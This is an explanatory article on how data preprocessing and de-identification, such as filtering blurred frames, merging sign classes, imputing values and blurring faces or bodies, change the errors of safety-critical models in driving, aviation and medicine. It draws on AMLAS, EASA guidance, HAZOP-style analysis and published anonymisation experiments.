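# How data preprocessing and de-identification change what safety-critical models learn

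## What preprocessing is and how it changes what a model learns

Preprocessing is any operation that removes, alters or re-expresses collected data before engineers train a machine-learning model on them. Examples include discarding blurred photographs, shrinking images to a common size and filling a gap in a patient's record. De-identification is preprocessing that removes or alters details that could reveal who a record or image is about. Privacy law often requires de-identification, and few learning algorithms can use a raw hospital export without preprocessing. But every such operation changes the examples from which the model learns, so it can also change the model's mistakes, some of which can kill people when the model is used in a hospital, a car or an aircraft.

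### Learning from examples

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A learning algorithm produces the rule, rather than a programmer. It starts from a formula with many adjustable numbers, compares the formula's outputs on the training examples with the correct answers (the labels), and adjusts the numbers until the total error is small. Developers hope the rule then generalises, meaning that it also gives correct outputs for inputs outside the training data.

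This procedure doesn't specify which features of the input the rule should rely on, so the rule can use any that lower the error. Each example normally counts once, so common kinds of example shape the rule more than rare ones. The training distribution is how often each kind occurs in the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often assume training data, test data and the inputs met in use all follow the same distribution. This assumption fails when, for example, a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. It is therefore important to state a system's operational design domain, the range of operating conditions its makers intend it for.

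A model is safety-critical when its errors can contribute to harm that nobody can simply reverse or ignore, even if the model controls nothing directly. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) contrasts errors in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars with those in smartphone camera software, where the owner can delete a spoiled photograph. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes one such model, which detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxies so that the system can warn a distracted crew.

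Pai also gives the formula that explains why a good average can mislead. Write Pr(x) for the probability that input x occurs in use, and let 1(x) equal 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

probability of failure = sum over all x of 1(x) · Pr(x).

Overall accuracy weights each kind of error by how often it occurs, regardless of how much harm it does. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a model that always answers "no tumour" is right 99 percent of the time, but its miss rate, the share of real cases it fails to detect, is 100 percent.

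Real models fail in less obvious ways. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's score was the chance that it ranks a random positive scan above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 on patients without one. Untreated collapsed lungs are the life-threatening ones, but 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test data had drains, so the treated patients dominated the overall score. A second model, for hip fractures, missed 1.9 percent of fractures overall but 10 percent of subtle ones.

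A subgroup is a part of the data that shares some feature, such as patients without a drain. Nobody had labelled that subgroup until a radiologist reviewed the model's errors by eye. This is a common problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have. De-identification can make the problem worse because it may remove the detail needed to find a subgroup, such as a patient's exact age or hospital.

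### From raw data to training data

Ashmore and colleagues divide data preparation into collection, preprocessing, augmentation (making extra examples from existing ones, for instance by mirroring images) and analysis, which shows where the data are still too sparse. These steps produce training data and separate verification data, which developers use only to judge the finished model. The group's definition of preprocessing is narrower than the one above because it covers only a one-to-one mapping from each collected sample to an adjusted one, perhaps with a label attached. It leaves out the deletion of records, which can matter as much as altering them.

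In *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* (Anghel, Anghel and colleagues, 2026), preprocessing hospital records starts with the clinical team deciding which patients to include, what outcome the model should predict, and which measurements would already exist at the moment of prediction. The team then works out why values are missing and converts units, codes and dates to a common form. A laboratory result may be missing because the doctor saw no need for the test, in which case the gap carries information about the patient. Imputation, which fills the gap with an estimate, can erase that information. For medical images, *A Guideline for Open-Source Tools to Make Medical Imaging Data Ready* lists similar steps of sorting, filtering, tagging and converting, along with normalisation, which rescales values to a common range or spread.

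De-identification often comes first, at the source, and the model's developers may never see the original data. Developers of commercial systems frequently have no direct connection to a hospital's image archive, according to *On the Analyses of Medical Images Using Traditional Machine Learning Techniques*. *Automated algorithm for medical data structuring, and segmentation using artificial intelligence* describes a workflow in which staff de-identify the data inside the hospital's secure system, and the key linking each record to its patient never leaves that system. In *Documenting the de-identification process of clinical and imaging data*, Kondylakis, Catalan and colleagues (2024) compared five European cancer-imaging projects, one of which issues new patient identifiers and keeps no table linking them to the old ones.

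European rules encourage the same practice. According to *Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments*, users of the European Health Data Space, the EU's framework for reusing health records in research, receive data in anonymised form in principle and in pseudonymised form (with stand-ins replacing the identifying details) where necessary. In *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies*, a non-binding expert document, Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026) advise pseudonymising data as early as possible where appropriate. This is sound privacy practice, but it also means that someone else has usually already preprocessed the data a developer calls raw.

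### Selection, transformation and changed labels

A preprocessing step can change the training distribution by dropping examples, rewriting them, or changing the answers attached to them. To distinguish these changes, let p(x) be example x's share of the collected data.

Selection keeps x with some probability s(x). The new distribution is

p′(x) = p(x)s(x) / Z,

where Z is the share of all the data that survives, so that the new shares again add up to one. Suppose that 5 percent of the frames in a driving data set show night scenes, and that a filter against blur keeps 95 percent of the day frames but only 40 percent of the night frames. The filter discards less than 8 percent of the data, which sounds mild, yet the share of night scenes drops from 5 percent to about 2.2 percent. The correct answer for any given night frame has not changed. The model simply has fewer chances to learn it,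 and Hodge and colleagues warn of the end point, a traffic sign so rare in the training images that the model may not learn it at all.

Statisticians can sometimes undo selection by giving the remaining examples extra weight. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) shows that weighting each remaining example by Z/s(x) restores the original distribution in expectation. In the driving example, each remaining night frame would count about 2.3 times. The correction only works if s(x) is above zero everywhere, because if the filter removed every night frame, there are none left to reweight. It also needs a decent estimate of s(x). Cortes and colleagues get theirs by comparing the remaining examples with the full pool, so someone must have kept the pool or at least counted it. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that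 the resulting errors can become very large when selection is severe. Ashmore and colleagues add that reweighting can do little for deep neural networks that train for many passes over the data, so it is safer to keep the night frames in the first place.

Transformation replaces each example x with T(x). If two different examples a and b have T(a) = T(b), no model given only the transformed data can tell them apart, and it must get one of them wrong if they need different answers. For example, shrinking an image can reduce a distant child and a distant bollard to the same three grey pixels.

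Processing an input cannot add information about its label, and the best possible classifier working from the processed input T(x) makes at least as many errors as the best possible one working from the original input x. Preprocessing can still help real classifiers because they learn from limited examples. For an idealised problem with two classes, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that, with any finite training set, some reduction in the number of measurements per input lowers the error rate, to a close approximation. The reduction discards directions in which the classes do not differ, where a small sample supplies mostly noise, and keeps the full distance between the class averages.

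That is a valid argument for preprocessing, but it concerns average error. A measurement that distinguishes sick from healthy in only one patient in a thousand hardly changes the class averages, so a reduction built to preserve those averages could discard it as noise. Some merging is also clearly good for safety. Ashmore and colleagues mention patient identifiers that happen to have distinctive values for people already diagnosed. A model can score well by reading the identifier, and de-identification prevents this.

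Changing labels leaves the input x the same but alters the answer that training treats as correct. Ashmore and colleagues note that human labellers are likely to disagree about whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. A clean-up rule that labels every such person a cyclist trains a pedestrian detector to ignore them. The reliability of a label also depends on its source. Anghel and colleagues regard a diagnosis confirmed by tissue examination as far more reliable than one inferred from an administrative code. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked a set of bone and joint X-rays and found that only 60 percent of the scans showing degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". Training on the other 40 percent rewarded the model for calling diseased joints normal.

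A single operation can do several of these things at once. Shrinking an image transforms it, and also makes the label "pedestrian" wrong if the pedestrian disappears but the label stays.

### Steps that run only in training

Some preprocessing steps also run in the deployed system. If engineers shrink every training image to 224 by 224 pixels, the car's software shrinks each live frame to that size before the model receives it. Other steps apply only to the training data. Engineers can't correct labels on a live video feed because it has none, and a hospital that removes identifying details from its archive for research does not usually remove them from a current patient's scan.

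A preprocessing step applied only during training creates a mismatch, because the model learns from T(x) but receives x in deployment. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on street images with blurred faces will receive images with sharp faces. Selection also creates a mismatch by changing how often different kinds of input appear, unless the deployed system refuses the inputs that the filter excluded, for example by asking for a new scan when the first is blurred. Verification data may not expose the problem if they went through the same blurring or filter, because they then resemble the training data more than the deployment inputs.

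Preprocessing steps meant to run in both training and deployment can still differ between the two, a problem engineers call training-serving skew. *SysNoise* (2023) traced accuracy losses of up to about 10 points to small differences between training and deployed systems, including different software for decoding and resizing images. The cause is often missing information. In interviews for *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), 62 percent of the mismatches involving training data were due to too little detail about how a team had derived the data from raw data. Teams sometimes accept a difference because live data need faster processing, as *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) reports. The standard remedy, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends, is to run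 the same shared code in training and deployment.

Using the same preprocessing code in training and deployment does not help with label corrections. It would work for face blurring, but the deployed car would then discard facial detail that might have helped it. A developer therefore has to choose between losing that detail and accepting a mismatch between training and deployment data.

### Learning the processing itself

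Compression, sharpening and resizing each change pixel values in a characteristic pattern, usually too faint for a person to notice. If the processing varies across the data set and the variation correlates with the labels, the model will learn to use the pattern like any other cue. For example, if a cancer centre's software blacks out a corner of each scan and a general clinic's software does not, a model trained on scans from both can lower its error by using the blacked-out corner to predict cancer, because scans from the cancer centre are more likely to show it.

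Image models pick up such marks. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 models that turn pictures into lists of numbers. For models trained on images with captions, a simple classifier given only those numbers could often identify the compression, sharpening or resizing setting more than 80 percent of the time, against 17 to 33 percent for guessing. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, deliberately tied compression settings to image categories. The tighter the tie, the higher the accuracy on test images compressed according to the same scheme, but strong ties lowered accuracy on the original test images.

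It is less certain how much this matters in ordinary data. Stojnić and colleagues measured the natural link between compression and category in the standard ImageNet collection at only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the steep losses occurred in data where they had deliberately made that link stronger. Medical data pooled from several hospitals may be more affected, because sites differ in both their patients and their software. *Beyond Metadata* lists site-specific artefacts among the cues behind known failures.

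When Stojnić and colleagues assigned the compression settings at random in the same experiment, regardless of category, the trained model retained almost no trace of them. This suggests that developers who can choose the processing should make it independent of the label. Those who receive data already processed can ask the hospital to run the finished model on the untouched originals, inside the hospital's own system, and compare the results with those from the processed data.

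## Deriving data requirements from safety requirements

Before a team can tell whether a preprocessing step has removed something important, it must decide what the processed data need to contain. Safety engineers do this by starting with an accident the system could contribute to and deriving a safety requirement, a stated limit on the model's errors. From that they derive data requirements, the properties the data must have for the model to stay within the limit.

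AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York that includes deriving data requirements from safety requirements. It produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs.

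### The stop-sign example

A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed. Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, which a team might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance then gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches, so the frame rate matters too, as does the number of detections the car needs before it brakes. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad road determine how far away it must see the sign. The result is three safety requirements for the detector:

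- It must detect any stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95 percent of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none must be below 1 percent in each frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The first requirement is only safe if it applies to each sign separately. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or roughly 180 frames at 30 frames per second. If a detector misses a sign in 9 of those frames, it has many other chances to detect it. But a detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and always misses the twentieth also succeeds in 95 percent of frames overall. Misses tend to cluster because the fog or branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. The data therefore need enough examples of each difficult condition for the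 team to check the limit under that condition as well as on average.

The next stage of AMLAS turns these limits into measures that machine-learning engineers can compute. In the example, the detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how closely its boxes fit the signs. Paterson and colleagues add that developers must show that a model with this score also meets the three original requirements. This is necessary because a detector that finds the sign in 90 percent of frames, never finds it in the other 10 percent and raises no false alarms would score 0.90 but miss the sign in twice as many frames as the first requirement allows.

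The score must also hold across the operating conditions. The example lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four states of glare (none, or light at one of three angles), three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obscuration up to 50 percent, and three degrees of damage to the sign.

### Four properties of the data

AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties, and the example has at least one requirement for each:

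- Relevance is how well the data represent the system and the environment in which it will work. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera, and every road sign in them must be one found on UK roads.
- Completeness is how well the data cover the listed conditions for every class of sign. There must be images of each viable combination of conditions.
- Accuracy concerns how far variations in collecting, preprocessing and labelling the data could stop the model from meeting its safety requirements. Each labelled box must contain the entire stop sign, even where something obscures part of it.
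- Balance concerns the number of examples in each class. There must be equally many of each sign in the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules.

Completeness is hard to achieve because even a short list of conditions produces many combinations. The levels multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for each sign. Some are not viable, but 20 images of each would come to 34,560 images per sign. Paterson and colleagues describe finding too few images with heavy rain and adding synthetic ones. Counting one condition at a time in this way is a useful start, but a data set can contain plenty of rain, darkness and damaged signs without a single image of a damaged sign on a dark, rainy night. A filter that discards a few percent of the images can remove every example of many rare combinations, so the team should count the combinations again after each filter.

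The relevance requirements also mean filtering the example's images, which come from Germany, to find and remove signs that do not apply in the UK. If developers delete whole images, they also lose any stop signs in them. Because Germans drive on the right, most German signs stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones, which a check on the type of sign would not catch.

Accuracy is the property that most directly limits preprocessing. AMLAS calls for acceptable limits on the variation that preprocessing introduces, but the worked example sets a limit only for labels. Comparable limits for preprocessing might be a minimum width in pixels, after resizing, for a stop sign 80 metres away, and a maximum shift in the sign's red colour after lighting correction. The team should set these limits before processing the data, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever damage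 it finds.

### What merging and undersampling cost

The example's dataset has too few images of certain wildlife warning signs, so Paterson and colleagues merge those classes into one. It has more images of speed-limit signs than necessary, so they discard some, which is called undersampling. These steps balance the classes without adding any images of rare signs.

Merging classes changes the labels and therefore what the requirement means. The data now have equal numbers of images for each class, but there are fewer classes than signs in the Highway Code. This may not matter if the car should respond to every wildlife warning in the same way. But if it should slow down more for wild horses than for toads, merging removes the distinction it needs. Merging can also hide failures, much as patients with chest drains hid the missed collapsed lungs that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. If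 nine in ten images in the merged class show deer, a model that finds every deer but misses all the other animals still finds 90 percent of the class. Developers can easily avoid this by keeping the original label in a separate field and reporting the miss rate for each original sign.

Undersampling can make a complete dataset incomplete. Suppose 10 of the speed-limit images show heavy rain at night, and the team keeps one speed-limit image in ten at random. The chance of losing all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Discarding speed-limit images might also cause more false alarms, because the detector learns from signs with red borders that not every red sign means stop.

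The team may not have needed to discard anything. AMLAS defines balance as having enough examples of each class to meet the safety requirements, which is less strict than the equal numbers required in the worked example. A surplus of speed-limit signs does not violate that definition. If the surplus would dominate training, engineers can sample equally from each class during training and keep the full collection. The team would still need more photographs of wildlife signs to fix that shortage.

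Verification data need not be balanced. Paterson and colleagues recommend including more of the realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Balancing the whole collection before setting the verification data aside could remove these images.

### Requirements in aviation and road vehicles

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets similar expectations in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Applicants for approval should state quality requirements for all training, testing and verification data. These cover origin, accuracy, resolution and completeness, among other things, and any necessary manipulation of the data, for which the paper's example is anonymisation. A team should therefore specify de-identification in advance with the other requirements,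 even if a privacy office or an outside supplier carries it out.

Three objectives then govern data preparation:

- DM-03: define the preparation operations so that they properly address the requirements, including those on data quality.
- DM-04: define and document the preprocessing operations, such as converting units, filling gaps and dealing with extreme values.
- DM-05: where it applies, define and document how the preprocessed data become features, the measurements that the learning algorithm receives. An example is combining positions and times into speeds.

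Under DM-04, EASA adds that applicants should have a mechanism to ensure that the data still meet the quality requirements "after any data transformation". This is stricter than inspecting only the finished data set. It is also more useful, because a final inspection might reveal that the night images are missing but not which step removed them. To check completeness, EASA suggests, among other things, dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals and counting the data points in each combination of intervals, as in the stop-sign example.

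The agency leaves most of the method to the applicant. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use for objectives of this kind. The count also depends on a good list of conditions, and experts who write such lists early in a project often leave something out. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the boundary of the operating conditions from recorded data instead. Their method gives every recorded situation a zone of influence that fades with distance, and a new situation counts as inside the boundary if the combined influence there is high enough. A team using this method should apply it to the data from before any filtering. Otherwise, conditions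 that a filter removed will appear to lie outside the system's intended use, and the team may not notice that data for them is missing.

None of these aviation documents was binding law as of September 2026. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that month, gives their dates. Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. Proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, appeared on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. The third document, NPA 2025-07, is a notice of proposed amendment from 10 November 2025, in which EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The conference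 paper still describes Issue 03 and the notice as proposals, so Issue 02 was the latest finished edition. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* states that the rulemaking builds on Issue 02, so work towards DM-03 to DM-05 is unlikely to be wasted.

For road vehicles, the closest counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It defines a separate life cycle for data sets, from requirements and design through verification and validation to maintenance. It also calls for a safety analysis of the data set to find shortcomings that could lead the model to violate its safety requirements.

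### Finding hazards with guide words

One way to do such an analysis is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry. A team follows each flow through a plant and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to identify possible deviations, asking what could cause each one and what would happen next. In a data pipeline, the team would follow the data. Molloy (2022) adapts such methods to the perception systems of autonomous machines and explains the choice of guide words.

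The guide words "lost", "altered", "too few" and "delayed" cover much of what preprocessing can do to data. The team first draws the pipeline, including any steps that a hospital or supplier performs before handing over the data. For each step and guide word, the team then records a possible deviation, its cause, the model error it could produce and the harm that could follow. If the harm is serious, the team adds a data requirement to prevent the deviation and a test to detect it.

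"Delayed" shows how this can produce a requirement that nobody had thought of. Suppose the correct position of each stop sign comes from a second sensor whose clock runs behind the camera's. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 1.2 metres in about 90 milliseconds, so a lag that long would use up the entire position tolerance in the labels and leave none for the model's errors. The two clocks therefore have to agree to within much less than 90 milliseconds.

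*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety of AI-based Clinical Decision* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of this kind on patient records. The model predicts whether people with type 2 diabetes have a high risk of hypertension, or high blood pressure. The analysis concentrated on body mass index (BMI), the most important input. With the guide word "no", the team found that an ethnic group with a higher genetic risk might be absent from the records, so the model would never learn to assess that group. With "part of", they found that BMI values might be missing from some records, and that poor imputation would make predictions worse for patients with a high or low BMI. With "early", they found that BMI values might be out of date by the time of diagnosis, which could make the model underestimate the risk.

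The second of these findings is relevant to the EASA paper, which gives the mean as the usual replacement for a missing value. Ryan Conmy and colleagues warn that filling gaps with a column's mean can bias the results, and they used a second set of models to estimate the missing values instead. They did not measure how much this or their other safeguards reduced the model's errors. One safeguard was to show the clinician records of similar patients from the training data. The hospital would have to anonymise those records first to protect confidentiality, and the team left open whether they would still be useful.

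The study also has a gap that other teams can avoid, because the researchers selected their data and trained a model before they began the hazard analysis. The database held over 14,000 kinds of clinical record, too many to analyse one by one, so they kept 20 that were recorded often and filled in the missing values. An uncommon measurement that matters greatly for a few patients could have been dropped before anyone considered the effect of losing it. Applying the guide words to processing steps rather than to individual measurements would help, because even 14,000 kinds of record may pass through only a dozen steps. For example, a team that applied "lost" to the step that keeps 20 kinds of record would notice the problem immediately.

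The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) has a longer checklist of 24 properties of data whose loss can be a hazard, including completeness, resolution, timeliness and having neither too much data nor too little. An earlier edition added "insufficient" to its guide words. The 2026 edition also describes a 2020 HAZOP in which the team considered what happens when a system detects and rejects bad data, but overlooked what happens if the rejection continues for a long time. The same oversight is easy to make with a training filter. Rejecting one blurred frame is harmless, but if a camera mists up every cold morning, the filter will remove cold mornings from the training data.

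The table below applies the four guide words to steps from the driving and medical examples, with one row for de-identification. A real project would set the missing numbers from its own safety requirements.

| Step | Possible harm | Data requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding blurred frames (lost) | The car misses signs in fog or at night | Every viable combination of conditions keeps a minimum number of images | Count images per combination before and after the filter |
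| Shrinking images (altered) | The car sees a distant stop sign too late to brake | A sign 80 metres away keeps a minimum width in pixels | Measure the smallest labelled signs after resizing |
| Blurring faces and number plates (altered) | The blur covers part of a sign, and the model learns from a damaged example | No blurred area overlaps a labelled sign | Compare the blurred areas with the sign labels and count overlaps |
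| Merging or undersampling sign classes (too few) | The model fails on a rare sign and the average hides it | Each original sign keeps its own label and a minimum number of images | Count images and report the miss rate by original label |
| Filling in missing BMI values (altered) | The model underestimates risk for patients with a very high BMI | The error of the estimates stays within a set limit in every BMI range | Hide known values, estimate them and compare the errors by range |
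| Matching sign positions to video frames (delayed) | The car places the sign at the wrong junction | The clocks agree to well within 90 milliseconds | Record one event with both sensors and compare the times |

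## Removing identities from images, video and medical scans

A rule that no blurred area may overlap a labelled sign protects the signs in a driving data set. But blurring still deliberately changes how people look, and a pedestrian detector must learn to find them. How much this matters depends on how large the faces are, what the model has to do, and how the software finds and alters each person.

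### How an anonymiser works

An image anonymiser first locates the regions that could identify someone, usually faces and number plates, and then alters the pixels inside them. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, use formulas of this form:

new image = I · (1 − M) + R · M.

Here I is the original image, M is 1 inside the region and 0 everywhere else, and R is the replacement. For masking, R is plain grey. For blurring, R is a smoothed copy of the original, and for pixelation, it is a copy made of coarse blocks. For synthetic replacement, R is a new face or body generated by an image model.

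Some generators never receive the pixels they replace, so they hide those pixels as thoroughly as a mask does. Others modify the original face. *Learning to Anonymize Faces for Privacy Preserving Action Detection* (2018), for example, describes an anonymiser trained against a face identifier. The anonymiser changes the face until the identifier fails, while keeping the information another model uses to recognise the person's actions. Modifying a face can preserve its expression, but Hukkelås and Lindseth warn that such methods don't guarantee that the original identity is gone.

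The first stage can involve a lot of work. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) describes a system that uses one model to outline whatever a text prompt names, such as "person" or "license plate". The system enlarges the image of each vehicle to search it for plates and passengers. A second model fits a three-dimensional body to each person and estimates which way the head is turned. The system then blurs the head, unless only the back of it is visible or the face is less than 8 pixels across. It paints plates solid white because someone might reconstruct a blurred plate by combining several video frames. An optional last step paints a synthetic head in the same pose.

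### Missed faces, false detections and discarded images

Buettner and colleagues compared their software with four other tools on 300 of their own frames, in which they had marked 349 faces by hand. They counted a face as protected if the blur covered at least 80 percent of the face's bounding box.

| Tool | Faces protected | Blurs where there was no marked face |
|---|---|---|
| Buettner and colleagues' software | 97.1% | 149 |
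| deface | 96.6% | 414 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 486 |
| EgoBlur, lower detection threshold | 59.9% | 148 |
| EgoBlur, default threshold | 42.7% | 3 |
| Autoware anonymizer | 10.6% | 4 |

The comparison favours their own software, because they had set its thresholds on these recordings. But the software also protected the most faces on PP4AV, a public driving data set they had kept out of development. It protected 97.8 percent of faces there, against 82.1 percent for UrbanAnonymizer. The two EgoBlur rows show that lowering the threshold protects more faces but also blurs more things that aren't faces.

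A missed face is mainly a privacy failure, and the risk is greater in video because each person can appear in many frames. If software blurred 97 percent of faces in each frame and misses were independent, a person filmed in 30 frames would have a 60 percent chance (1 − 0.97³⁰) of appearing unblurred at least once. In reality, misses cluster on the same people, so fewer people are exposed, but each appears unblurred in more frames.

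Missed faces also affect what a model learns, because they stay sharp and are not a random sample. Faces behind glass, for example, tend to be harder to detect. If a face detector works less well on dark skin, dark-skinned people lose more privacy, and blur becomes a cue linked to skin colour. Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, tried to reduce such gaps in traffic-camera images from Bengaluru by correcting each frame's colour and contrast before searching it for faces.

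False detections cause tools to blur parts of the image that identify nobody. On PP4AV, UrbanAnonymizer made 46,097 false face blurs in 3,203 frames, or about 14 per frame, while Buettner and colleagues' software made about 2 per frame. They rank tools by the share of faces protected, because in their view a missed face is irreversible and a false detection only blurs a few pixels. That ranking is sensible for privacy but incomplete for safety, because a distant traffic light may consist of only a few pixels. A team should also count how many false blurs fall on objects named in its safety requirements.

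Some teams discard images in which the detector finds nothing to hide. Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval*, did this with a collection of celebrity portraits and lost 643 of 162,770 training images, or 0.4 percent. As with the blur filter and the night frames, even a small loss overall could be a large share of one subgroup, such as faces in profile. The same rule would be much worse for street scenes, where it would delete any frame whose only pedestrian is walking away from the camera. It is safer to keep such images and have a person check a sample for missed faces.

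### What anonymised training images do to person detection

Hukkelås and Lindseth ran the most informative experiment on how anonymisation affects training. They anonymised only the training images, trained standard models on them, and tested the models on original images. This matches conditions in a deployed car, whose cameras record unaltered faces. They trained each model three times and averaged the scores.

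The experiments used three image collections. Cityscapes and BDD100K contain street scenes filmed from cars, and the task was to outline each person. COCO contains everyday photographs, and the task was to find body keypoints, such as the eyes, shoulders and knees. The scores below are average precision for people, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Training images | Cityscapes, outlines | BDD100K, outlines | COCO, keypoints |
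|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 | 65.2 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 | 53.5 |
| Faces masked | 34.9 | 31.4 | 52.0 |
| Synthetic faces | 35.0 | 31.6 | 60.6 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Bodies masked | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Synthetic bodies | 20.3 | 12.8 | 15.6 |

Performance collapsed after whole-body blurring because nearly every labelled person in the training data was blurred. The models learned to detect blurred shapes, and the test images contained none. These models would be useless in a car, even though people were easy to see in every test image.

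Face blurring lowered performance by 11.7 points on COCO but had almost no effect on the street scenes. The main reason is probably that the face detector found faces for a larger share of the people in COCO. It found a face for 64 percent of them, compared with 25 percent in the Cityscapes training images (4,456 of 17,919 people) and 7 percent in BDD100K. Most people in the street scenes are also small, with boxes that cover less than 1 percent of the image. The Cityscapes result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model learns from people with blurred faces, because three-quarters of the people had no blurred face.

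On COCO, the models also became worse at drawing a box around the whole person, so the loss was not limited to keypoints on the face. The box score fell from 55.7 to 50.3. Hukkelås and Lindseth think the models learned to associate blur with human bodies. Their supplement shows that the score fell by 0.7 points for people who appear small in the image, 10.6 for medium-sized people and 5.2 for large ones.

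An overall score can hide such losses. When Hukkelås and Lindseth trained a model to outline every kind of object in COCO, face blurring lowered the average box score across all classes only from 40.9 to 40.7, but it lowered the score for people from 55.3 to 51.9. On BDD100K, the average rose slightly with face blurring, while the score for pedestrians fell slightly.

Synthetic bodies did much better than blurred ones but far worse than the originals. The generator worked at a fixed resolution and often produced unnatural figures at other sizes. When Hukkelås and Lindseth left bodies smaller than 32 by 32 pixels unaltered, the BDD100K score rose from 12.8 to 19.9. The generator also received only a crop around each person, so a figure's lighting might not match the street. Matching the figure's brightness and colour to the original raised the Cityscapes score from 20.3 to 21.5.

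Body blurring may do little harm to a model that doesn't need to find pedestrians. Hukkelås and Lindseth removed the "person" class from the Cityscapes task and found that blurring had no consistent effect on scores for cars, buses or trucks. But the score for riders fell from 25.9 to 24.4, probably because people on foot and people on bicycles overlap in the images. A team that blurs pedestrians in data for a vehicle-only model should therefore check cyclists separately.

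### Why other studies disagree

Two driving data sets support the finding that anonymizing faces does little harm to a model's accuracy. In *Zenseact Open Dataset*, Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023) trained two detectors on original images, blurred images and images with synthetic faces and license plates, drawn from 100,000 frames recorded in 14 European countries. On original test images, one detector scored 22.4 for pedestrians after training on originals, 22.4 after training on images with synthetic replacements and 22.2 after training on blurred images.

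Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *R-LiViT*, filmed three German road junctions from a mast, then found and blurred all visible faces, licence plates and other identifying marks by hand. Their three detectors scored 37.7, 34.6 and 31.9 at detecting people when trained on the original images, and 37.6, 34.7 and 31.3 when trained on the blurred ones.

Other studies found that anonymization worsened performance. *Impacts of Data Anonymization on Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou and Beyerer, 2022) reports statistically significant effects on models that assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, every method Zhou and Beyerer tried except synthetic replacement significantly worsened results for people in Cityscapes, while vehicles were largely unaffected. Cutting faces out did the most damage, followed by blurring. *Balancing Privacy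 and Accuracy* (Lee and You, 2024) used COCO, where Chen and colleagues report that masking and distortion caused the largest losses. Results also worsened for objects that often appear alongside people.

Differences in the images explain part of the disagreement. Mirlach and colleagues' camera stood 4.5 metres above the road, and most of the people were far away. The images contain about 21,000 labelled people but only 5,122 blurred regions, including number plates and advertisements, so at most about a quarter of the people had a blurred face, close to the share in Cityscapes. COCO has far more large faces, and both studies that used it found losses.

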